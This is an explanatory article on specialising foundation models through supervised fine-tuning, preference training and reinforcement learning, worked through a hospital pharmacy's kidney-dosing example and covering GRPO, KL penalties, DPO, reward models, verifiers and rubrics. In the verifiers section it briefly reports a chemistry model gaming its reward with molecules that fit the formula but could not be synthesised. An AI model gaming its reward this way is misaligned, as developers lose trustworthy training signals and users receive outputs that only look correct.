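# Specialising a foundation model with reinforcement learning: how it works, what it costs beside supervised fine-tuning, and when it is worth it

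## What are the ways to specialise a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks without adapting it first. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers pre-train these models by running the network over an enormous collection of text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The model can then produce passable text on almost any subject, but the quality varies a good deal between subjects. Specialising the model means raising that quality in one domain, such as tax law or clinical pharmacy.

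Some ways of specialising a foundation model change only its input, not its weights. The others train the model further, and most of this training is called post-training. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) lists three main methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that a program can check. SFT trains the model on good answers. RL scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the practical debate about specialisation is about when RL is worth the extra trouble.

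### A pharmacy's problem

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a general model to answer questions about dose adjustment. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so an ordinary dose can build up to a toxic level in a patient whose kidneys are failing, while too low a dose of an antibiotic leaves the infection untreated. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) gives a typical question about an elderly patient who filters 62 millilitres of blood a minute and takes five named drugs: should any dose change, how, and on what authority? Hospitals already have software for the simplest cases. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* describes a program that flags prescriptions of the diabetes drug metformin when the patient's filtration rate is below 60, and a pharmacist then raises the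 matter with the prescriber. A language model might handle the questions that no fixed rule anticipates, but its wrong answers are dangerous because they read as smoothly as its right ones.

How the pharmacy should respond to a wrong answer depends on what the model lacked. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked the free 2025 versions of six chatbots to dose antibiotics for three hypothetical patients with acute kidney injury, and found different kinds of mistakes. A few answers cited papers that do not exist, because the model had no real source and produced something that looked like one. The model will also lack facts when the right answer depends on the hospital's own dosing handbook, if no developer has trained on it.

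In another answer, Claude had the facts but made mistakes in reasoning from them, so more facts would not have helped much. It correctly worked out how fast the dialysis circuit would clear the antibiotic meropenem for a toddler weighing 10 kilograms. It then recommended 320 to 400 milligrams a day, at most half of what the literature supports, and misplaced the decimal point when converting that dose to milligrams per kilogram per hour.

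The model also has to be reliable. When an investigator asked the same chatbot the same question three times, in a new session each time, the recommended daily dose often changed, in the worst case by a factor of eleven. A model that gives the right dose on one attempt in three can produce the right answer, but the pharmacy can't count on getting it. Format matters too, because a pharmacist on a busy ward needs the drug, the dose, the interval and a source, without a long explanation. Barbonus and colleagues deducted points for superfluous information and misused medical terms.

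The evidence on reliability is less settled than that factor of eleven suggests. Barbonus and colleagues collected 1,600 answers from four chatbots in 2024 and judged them highly reproducible. But they compared quality scores from two sessions eight days apart, and average scores over a hundred patients can stay steady even when individual doses change. Most of their patients also had only mild kidney impairment. Hambrick and colleagues compared the doses themselves, but on only three cases, all of them hard. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is still useful to separate the kinds of mistake, because they need different remedies and several can occur in one domain. *ADEPT* (2025), a paper on training models with domain text, contrasts mathematics, which tests reasoning and calculation, with medicine, which mostly requires understanding and memorising concepts, though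 dose adjustment requires both sets of skills.

### From prompting to reinforcement learning

The pharmacy can begin by writing a better prompt, with instructions, a template for the reply and a few worked examples. Prompting mainly affects the format of the reply, though asking for intermediate steps sometimes improves reasoning too. How much a model can learn this way is unclear. Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that the first tests of GPT-3 with examples in the prompt left open whether the examples taught it new tasks or helped it recognise tasks from its training.

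In retrieval, software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and places them in the prompt beside the question. This supplies missing facts and is especially useful for facts that change, since the pharmacy can replace a page of its handbook without retraining anything. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* reports a trial in which pharmacists worked alongside a retrieval-based model to catch prescribing errors. But a model can't always use the right page, even when it is in the prompt. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes the software company C3 AI, whose in-house programming system appears in no public training data. With retrieval alone, models failed most of the company's coding tests.

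Continued pre-training runs the original next-token training for longer, on domain text such as pharmacology journals. It helps with facts and vocabulary that public text covers poorly. Companies usually include some general text in the mixture so the model keeps its other abilities, and Lorica reports that the information company Thomson Reuters used a mixture of 200 billion tokens. Practitioners run continued pre-training before SFT or RL, although a big run can cost more than everything that follows it. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) records the common assumption that it takes large amounts of data, and few hospital pharmacies own that much text.

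For SFT, the pharmacists write good answers to a set of questions, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. SFT is the natural fix when the model's answers are in the wrong format. It can also teach the model a way of reasoning if the written answers spell out the steps.

In preference training, the expert instead compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a separate scoring model and then apply RL with its scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Or they can train directly on the chosen and rejected answers, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists helpfulness, honesty and style among the usual targets. People recognise these qualities more easily than they can describe them, so preference training suits a model whose answers are roughly right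 but wrong in tone, for example too confident about an uncertain dose.

RL is the most complex method to run. The model attempts each training question several times, a scorer rates every attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is the most direct way to address unreliability, because it trains the model to do usually what it already does occasionally. It can also improve reasoning when the outcome can be scored. It is a poor way to teach the model a new fact, because there will be no correct attempts to reinforce. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with the task or seldom produces a good answer, and they describe SFT followed by RL as common practice where a reliable scorer exists. Lambert similarly says in *Q&A 3* that SFT lays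 the foundation and RL takes the model further on harder problems.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Suppose the pharmacy's model is asked the same question 100 times and recommends one gram a day in 60 replies, two grams in 30 and something else in ten. Those proportions roughly estimate the policy for that question. SFT, preference training and RL all change these proportions.

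A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer to imitate, written by an expert or a stronger model. For example, it might pair a dosing question with a pharmacist's worked answer that ends in the correct dose, two grams. A rollout is one complete answer that the policy generates during training, and the reward is the number that a rollout receives, perhaps 1 for the correct dose and 0 for any other. In the simplest form of RL, someone has to specify how to score answers, but nobody has to write good ones.

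Training is on-policy when it uses answers sampled from the current policy, and off-policy when the answers come from another source, such as a pharmacist, a different model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT on demonstrations is off-policy. RL for language models is mostly on-policy, and Jiang and colleagues use "RL" only for the on-policy kind. An off-policy dataset can be stored and used months later, whereas on-policy training has to generate new answers as the model changes.

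Strictly, a "reward model" is a model that has learned to predict how good an answer is, usually from people's comparisons between answers. People also use the phrase loosely for anything that produces a reward, including verifiers and judge models, which involve no such learning. A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a known result or rule, and a judge model is a general language model prompted to score answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide calls both "graders" and combines them in one example, a model that answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the reward comes from a verifier that checks whether the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") matches the reference, and half from a judge model that rates the explanation between zero and one. The pharmacy could do the same, with a verifier for the dose and a judge model for the reasons. It would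 need a reward model in the strict sense only if it wanted to train a scorer on its pharmacists' preferences.

Choosing which weights to train is a separate decision from choosing between SFT and RL. Full training adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights, attaches pairs of small matrices to some or all of the layers, and trains only those matrices. The product of each pair acts as a correction to the frozen weights. The matrices take up little space, so a hospital could keep one copy of a model and swap in a different set for each department. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by also storing the frozen weights at lower numerical precision. LoRA works with both SFT and RL, although people sometimes mistakenly describe it as an alternative to RL.

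### From InstructGPT to 2026

The current methods took shape in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. According to Türkoğlu, about 40 people supplied example answers for SFT and ranked model outputs, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and an RL algorithm then trained the language model on the reward model's scores. The whole process took a small fraction of the computation used for pre-training. In 2024 and 2025 developers increasingly used rewards that a program could check, especially in mathematics and code. Lambert and a team at the Allen Institute for AI used them in late 2024 to train Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, which it had trained with rules for correctness and layout and no prior SFT. OpenAI soon offered RL to outside organisations, mainly for use in law, finance and security, according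 to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. It is now withdrawing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Other companies sell RL training for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's cloud division extended its RL service to such models in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a platform for SFT and RL on models of up to a trillion parameters. One user is the investment firm Bridgewater, where Su, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on experts' labels to filter financial documents, as described in *Learning to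 Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026). Thomson Reuters went further and put an open-weight model through continued pre-training and several stages of post-training. According to Lorica, the resulting model handles 5 to 10 percent of the work that models do in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, while general commercial models and some smaller ones do the rest.

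## How do supervised and reward signals change a model's answers?

The pharmacy's model writes a dosing answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one token according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Both SFT and RL change these probabilities by calculating how to adjust the weights to make a particular token more likely, then making a small adjustment in that direction. The methods differ in which answers they apply this to and in how much they raise or lower each answer's probability.

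### The supervised loss

A loss is a number that training tries to lower. Take a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, and write π for the probability that the policy gives to a token. The SFT loss is

loss = − [ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

The symbols after each vertical bar stand for the text that comes before the token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient, which is the direction of change for the weights, raises the model's internal score for the demonstrated token in proportion to one minus the token's probability, and lowers the scores of the competing tokens. The least expected tokens therefore get the largest increases in score. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, a paper on adapting models to medicine, say this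 property makes SFT an efficient way to put new knowledge into a model.

SFT raises the probability of every token in a demonstration by the same rule, whether or not the token matters. If a pharmacist's demonstration begins "Thanks for checking" and ends "two grams once daily", the rule treats "Thanks" the same way as "two". nrehiew's blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* makes this point about words such as "therefore", which the loss treats exactly like a mathematical operator. The formula also doesn't include the model's previous habits, so SFT pulls the model towards the demonstrations however far they are from its usual answers. This is useful when the pharmacy wants a completely different format, but it is a drawback when the demonstrations contain quirks that nobody meant to teach.

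Another weakness of SFT is that the model only ever trains on predicting the next token of a pharmacist's text, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can then lead to a situation that no demonstration covered. Jiang and colleagues describe how such errors compound over a long answer.

### Turning a reward into a gradient

RL tries to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over answers sampled from the policy. The training program can't calculate how a small change in the weights would change the reward of a given answer, because the reward depends only on the finished text. But it can calculate how the change would affect the probability of producing that text. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible answers y, where r is the reward. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so

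gradient of expected reward = average over sampled answers of [ r(y) × gradient of log π(y) ]

This is the policy gradient. In effect, it is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with each answer's gradient multiplied by its reward.

Jiang and colleagues write SFT as a special case of RL in which the demonstrated answer gets a reward of one divided by its current probability, and every other answer gets zero. This division explains much of the difference between the methods. If a question has only two possible answers and the policy gives the right one with probability 0.01, SFT on the right answer raises its score with a strength of 0.99. The plain policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for the right answer, has an average strength of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. It is a hundred times weaker because the right answer turns up in only one sample in a hundred. Adding a teacher's answers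 to the rollouts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that in the usual formulas for doing this, the gradient on each teacher token still shrinks as the token's probability falls, which they call gradient starvation.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the plain policy gradient makes right answers more likely, but wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. RL methods therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy typically earns on the question, from each answer's reward to get its advantage. Training then makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes it much less noisy, which matters when each question has only a handful of samples.

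### One GRPO update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates its baseline from several of the model's answers to the same question. Suppose the pharmacy's model answers a dosing question eight times. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to the two answers with the correct dose and 0 to the other six. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Dividing these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, 0.433, gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58.

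Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to unusual results. A single correct answer among the eight would have had an advantage of +2.65, and a single wrong answer −2.65. With four of each, the advantages are +1 and −1.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the advantage of the whole answer, so it also raises the probability of incidental words in high-scoring answers. But if "Thanks" appears as often in the wrong answers as in the right ones, the increases and decreases roughly cancel over many groups. SFT has no such correction. Crediting the whole answer also means that if the model reaches the right dose through faulty arithmetic, training reinforces the faulty arithmetic. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version of GRPO that scored each reasoning step, and it did better than scoring only the outcome. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token.

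The last stage is to update the policy. Generating answers is slow, so developers may want to make several updates from one batch, but after the first update the answers come from an older version of the policy. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the answer. It also uses clipping, a safeguard from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). With a clipping range of 0.2, the objective gives no further reward for making a token in a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, or a token in a bad answer less than 0.8 times as likely. A rare token reaches these limits after a very small change in probability, such as from 0.001 to 0.0012. The program then samples new answers from the updated policy and repeats the process. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made only one update from each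 batch, so the ratio was still 1 at each update and clipping had no effect.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that introduced clipping, gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns to estimate from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. In principle, this lets PPO credit tokens individually. If the estimate rises after the model writes "reduce the dose", those words get a positive advantage. But the value function is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train for every token when the only score arrives at the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves the memory this network needs but often requires far more samples per prompt, because it compares each answer only with the others in its group. Choosing between PPO and GRPO may not affect the result much. In *Beyond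 Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to recall facts, and replacing GRPO with PPO changed each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Groups that give no signal

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the reward part of the update, although the pharmacy has paid to generate it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from questions beyond its current ability.

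If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. For a group of 64, the exponents are 64 instead of 8.

| Success rate on one attempt | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Groups of 64 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
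| 99% | 8% | 47% |

At a success rate of 1 percent, about 92 of every 100 groups of eight answers are wasted because they contain no rewarded answer. At 25 percent, only about one group in ten is wasted. A policy that almost never produces a rewarded answer gives RL almost nothing to reinforce, which is called the cold-start problem. Larger groups help, but generating a group of 64 takes eight times as much compute as generating a group of eight.

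The success rate depends partly on the scorer. Yang and colleagues first rewarded only answers that matched the reference wording exactly, and a Llama model's accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 30 to 32 percent. When they used a judge model that accepted other wordings, accuracy rose to 46 percent. They attribute the difference to sparse rewards, since exact matching marked many correct answers as failures. A pharmacy would have the same problem if its scorer accepted "2 g" but rejected "2000 mg".

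A model that fails every time in a test may still have a usable success rate. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the upper limit on the true rate after a run of failures. After 128 failures in a row, that limit is about 2.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, and a rate that high could produce an occasional success in a long training run. Yang and colleagues trained models only on questions whose correct answers had not appeared in 128 samples. The average reward began close to zero, then climbed as training reinforced the rare correct answers. On average, training on these questions alone produced 83 percent of the improvement from the full training set. However, RL did little on SimpleQA, a harder collection on which the models initially answered only about 4 to 5 percent of questions correctly.

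The usual remedy is a small amount of SFT before RL. Cai and colleagues tried it with five models on mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that a model could solve only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it had failed to solve in 256. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these twenty problems, and the model did SFT on them before GRPO. On average, this method raised pass@256, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also adjusted the difficulty of the RL problems from round to round, so the worked solutions may not account for the whole gain.

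### The KL penalty and its optimum

Many RL methods also penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, and then average over answers sampled from the new policy. The result is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Writing π₀ for the original model, the objective becomes

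objective = expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. A verifier is harder to fool than a reward model, and nrehiew notes that people who train with verifiers often weaken the penalty or drop it.

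This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution q by multiplying each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[ q(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes π₀ cancel, which leaves

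objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q)

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this result as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

A two-answer example, with numbers from Wu and colleagues, shows what the formula does. The original model gives the wrong dose with probability 0.9 and the right dose with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 for the wrong dose and 1 for the right one. If β is about 0.455, then exp(1/β) is 9. The wrong answer's weight stays at 0.9 and the right answer's rises to 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so dividing each by their sum gives both a probability of 0.5. This even split has the highest possible score on the objective, 0.27. An unchanged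 model would score 0.10, and a model that was always right would score −0.05 because the penalty would outweigh the reward. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the right answer's probability rises to 99.96 percent.

The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. So if one correct wording was originally four times as likely as another, it remains four times as likely under the ideal policy.

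### DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

GRPO and PPO approach this optimum by generating answers and scoring them, again and again. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to aim for it without sampling during training. Their method, DPO, starts from the rearranged formula above, which expresses the reward through the probabilities of the policy and the original model. The inconvenient part is Z, because calculating it would mean adding up every possible answer. But preference data only require differences between rewards. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability that an expert prefers one answer to another to be σ(difference in reward), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If a pharmacist's favourite has a reward one point higher, she should choose it about 73 percent of the time. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they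 share the same Z, and it cancels. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

loss = − log σ( β log[ π(w) / π₀(w) ] − β log[ π(l) / π₀(l) ] )

DPO's gradient pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In its usual form, the pharmacy collects these pairs once and needs neither a separate reward model nor new rollouts. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

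DPO also has a cold-start problem. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) applied DPO to models that had received no SFT and found little improvement on school mathematics. The original model often replied with a single word or phrase and no working, and the penalty in DPO limited its shift towards the long worked solutions in the preference data. Using less than 10 percent of the examples for SFT first improved results by 15 to 20 percent.

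Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler still. The model answers each question several times, a program discards the answers that fail a check, and SFT trains the model on the rest. For the pharmacy's group of eight, this means training on the two correct answers and discarding the other six. *DeepSeekMath* describes the methods with one formula, in which they differ mainly in where the answers come from and in the number that multiplies each answer's gradient. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, that number is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whereas GRPO would use +1.73 and −0.58 in this example. Wrong answers therefore contribute no gradient and lose probability only as the correct ones gain it. A perfect fit to the correct answers would reproduce the optimum above with no KL penalty.

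A group of answers that are all wrong is as useless here as in GRPO. A group that is all correct still adds training examples, so easy questions come to dominate unless developers limit the number of answers per question. A question that the model gets right 90 percent of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one that it gets right 10 percent of the time. Results also depend on which version of the model generates the answers. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on a fixed set of answers from the starting model with training on new answers from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well at first, but the new answers were clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO did better than either.

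### What reweighting cannot supply

RL can only reinforce answers that appear in the model's samples. The optimum multiplies the old probabilities, so an answer that started at zero would stay there. Wu and colleagues note that a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but an answer with one chance in a trillion will not appear in any practical number of samples. When Chen and colleagues tested models on an invented medicine, those trained with pure RL never learned its name, because the name never appeared in their samples. A drug code that appears only in the pharmacy's handbook raises the same problem. A local dose is different, because the model may guess "two grams" by luck and RL will reinforce the guess. The model then learns the answer to that question without learning the rule behind it.

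If RL mainly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce, a trained model should do much better than the original on one attempt, and the advantage should shrink as both get more attempts. Several experiments show this pattern. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL made majority-vote answers more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. In Yang and colleagues' work on factual recall, trained models needed one or two attempts to match what the originals achieved in 16 or 32, and by 256 attempts the difference was small. Of the test questions the original model got wrong, RL corrected about 52 percent of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in 128 samples, but only 6 to 13 percent of those where it had never appeared. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise concludes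 that models trained with verifiable rewards stay within the limits of their base models.

Wu and colleagues checked this question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, one RL-trained model succeeded on 96 percent of single attempts, compared with 12 percent for its base model, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. Across all the tasks, a later version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model could solve.

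Those losses occur because real training works from small groups of samples, whereas ideal reweighting can only make a correct answer easier to find. A rare but correct method that doesn't appear in a group isn't reinforced, while the common methods that do appear gain probability at its expense. SFT doesn't depend on the model's own samples, and in one comparison it avoided these losses. Wu and colleagues trained the same mathematics model on the same problems with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO scored 41 percent to SFT's 36 with one attempt, but SFT scored 67 percent to DAPO's 55 with 256 attempts.

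There is also evidence that RL can go further. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that learned single facts through SFT and then learned to combine them through RL. It answered new questions that required chains of four or five facts, which the paper presents as an ability beyond the model's baseline. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens, and a long answer may be very unlikely even when each step is fairly likely. Suppose a dosing problem needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It will get all ten right about six times in a million. If RL on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 90 percent, the model will solve the whole problem about 35 percent of the time, although the original model would almost certainly have failed in all of 256 attempts.

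## Where does the reward come from when only an expert can judge the answer?

With 5,000 training questions and eight answers to each, a single pass of GRPO would give the pharmacy 40,000 answers to score. No pharmacist has time for that, so RL in a specialised domain needs an automatic score that matches experts' judgements closely enough to train on. Developers can train a reward model on experts' comparisons, write a verifier, or give a judge model a rubric. They can reward the steps towards an answer as well as the answer.

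### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. Training adjusts it to give the higher score to whichever answer the pharmacists preferred. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also relies on. For one pair it is

loss = − log σ( r_better − r_worse )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, which means a 73 percent chance that a pharmacist prefers A. If she does, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. If she prefers B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. When 73 out of 100 pharmacists prefer A, the two effects cancel and the gap stays at one point.

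The score therefore reflects how consistently experts prefer an answer rather than how much better it is. If 95 percent of pharmacists reject one answer because the dose is fatal, and 95 percent reject another because it rambles, the reward model learns to score each about 3 points below the answer they preferred.

A trained reward model takes little compute to run because it reads each answer once and generates no text. Most of the cost comes from having experts compare answers. Like other preference training, the method suits qualities such as the tone of a letter to a patient.

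Experts often disagree about which answer is better. For *MedSonor* (2026), a paper on a medical model that can use clinical audio, six physicians compared answers from seven models without knowing which model wrote each answer. On the 18 comparisons that all six judged, two physicians gave the same verdict 59.6 percent of the time on average. They could also declare a tie, so this is stronger agreement than the same figure would be with only two options. The sample is small, though, and the 95 percent interval runs from 46 to 74 percent. A good reward model can agree with an individual expert more often than two experts agree with each other. If two experts each independently pick the better answer 80 percent of the time, they will agree on 68 percent of comparisons, while a perfect scorer will agree with either one on 80 percent.

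Agreement seems to be higher when the question is narrower. In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), licensed physicians checked answers against specific criteria and agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 labelled the criteria for the training data, and its labels matched the experts' 93.2 percent of the time. The reward model then learned a separate comparison for each criterion, so one answer could win on accuracy and the other on empathy. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test for medical reward models and judges, likewise had three general practitioners choose the better answer on six separate dimensions.

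An overall preference can also leave out what matters most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 5,200 comparisons in which clinicians picked the better of two answers and also rated each one for harmlessness and accuracy. Clinicians preferred the answer they considered more harmful in only 4 percent of comparisons, but in another 42 percent they gave both answers the same harmlessness rating. Many of these ties probably occurred because both answers were safe, but a reward model can't learn about harmlessness from a tie and will learn from whatever else differed. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, which understates completeness a little, since leaving out a warning can harm a patient.

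### Verifiers

A verifier avoids most of this disagreement by checking something with a definite answer. It might compare a dose with a reference, run a program against unit tests, or try a decision in a simulator. Verifiers are most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as in much of science.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that the research organisation FutureHouse trained on 640,730 chemistry problems. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, so ordinary software can read the model's answers. The basic reward was a format score multiplied by an accuracy score, each 0 or 1, so an answer in the wrong format earned nothing. The accuracy check depended on the task.

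| Task | How the verifier checks an answer |
|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | Software counts the atoms |
| Identify a natural compound from its formula and source | Software requires a similarity of at least 0.7 to the known structure |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | A predictive model estimates solubility, and software checks the other constraints |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | Software looks up the ingredients in catalogues, and a predictive model works out the product |
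| Predict scent, toxicity or receptor binding | Software compares a multiple-choice answer with the measured result |

Many molecules can share a formula, and this verifier can accept any of them without an answer key listing them all. FutureHouse used multiple-choice questions for properties that no program could calculate accurately. These questions cover 364 of the 375 subtasks but only about 2.5 percent of the problems, probably because the questions depend on laboratory measurements.

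Verifiers make mistakes too, especially when they contain a predictive model. FutureHouse checked proposed syntheses with the Molecular Transformer, whose published version scored 64.1 percent on FutureHouse's test of reaction prediction. It may have been more accurate on the synthesis problems, because they came from standard reaction templates. FutureHouse also had to stop the model it was training from earning rewards with molecules that fit the formula but that no chemist could make, so it added a check that every ring and small group of atoms had already appeared in a known molecule. This check will sometimes reject a new structure that is possible.

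Most of these checks take little compute, and most of the work is writing them and collecting known results. The all-or-nothing reward had another drawback, which was that at times the answers in up to 90 percent of groups were all correct or all wrong. Replacing all of those groups with mixed ones would have required about ten times as much sampling, so Narayanan and colleagues kept a store of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it. The finished model beat general-purpose models on every open-answer task and reached 70 percent on the reaction test after seeing 46,000 examples.

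The pharmacy could write a verifier to check the dose and the interval, provided that its pharmacists agree on the correct values and the verifier handles different units. A program could not easily check whether the answer gives a sensible reason or warns about the right side effects.

### Rubrics and judge models

A rubric breaks such a judgement into smaller ones. HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations, comes with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten for each conversation. A judge model reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind for training as well as testing. In one version, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

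reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A verifier that checks one result is the special case with a single criterion.

One of their examples is close to the pharmacy's problem. A patient's blood is dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones, applying the formula and recommending the safe dose, have a weight of 1.0 each. Three important criteria have a weight of 0.7 each, an optional one has 0.3, and one about the danger of overcorrection has 0.9. The weights add up to 5.3.

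Suppose a model applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but then recommends the full 780 milliequivalents, more than five times the recommended dose. The answer still meets one essential and one important criterion, so it receives a substantial reward of 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. Geng and colleagues avoid this with a reward formula in which each safety violation subtracts at least as much as an answer can gain from everything else, so an answer with even one violation scores zero or less.

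Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as a training signal by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing it on 1,000 others. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In the rubric runs below, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall mark, which worked slightly better than adding up weighted criteria.

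| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
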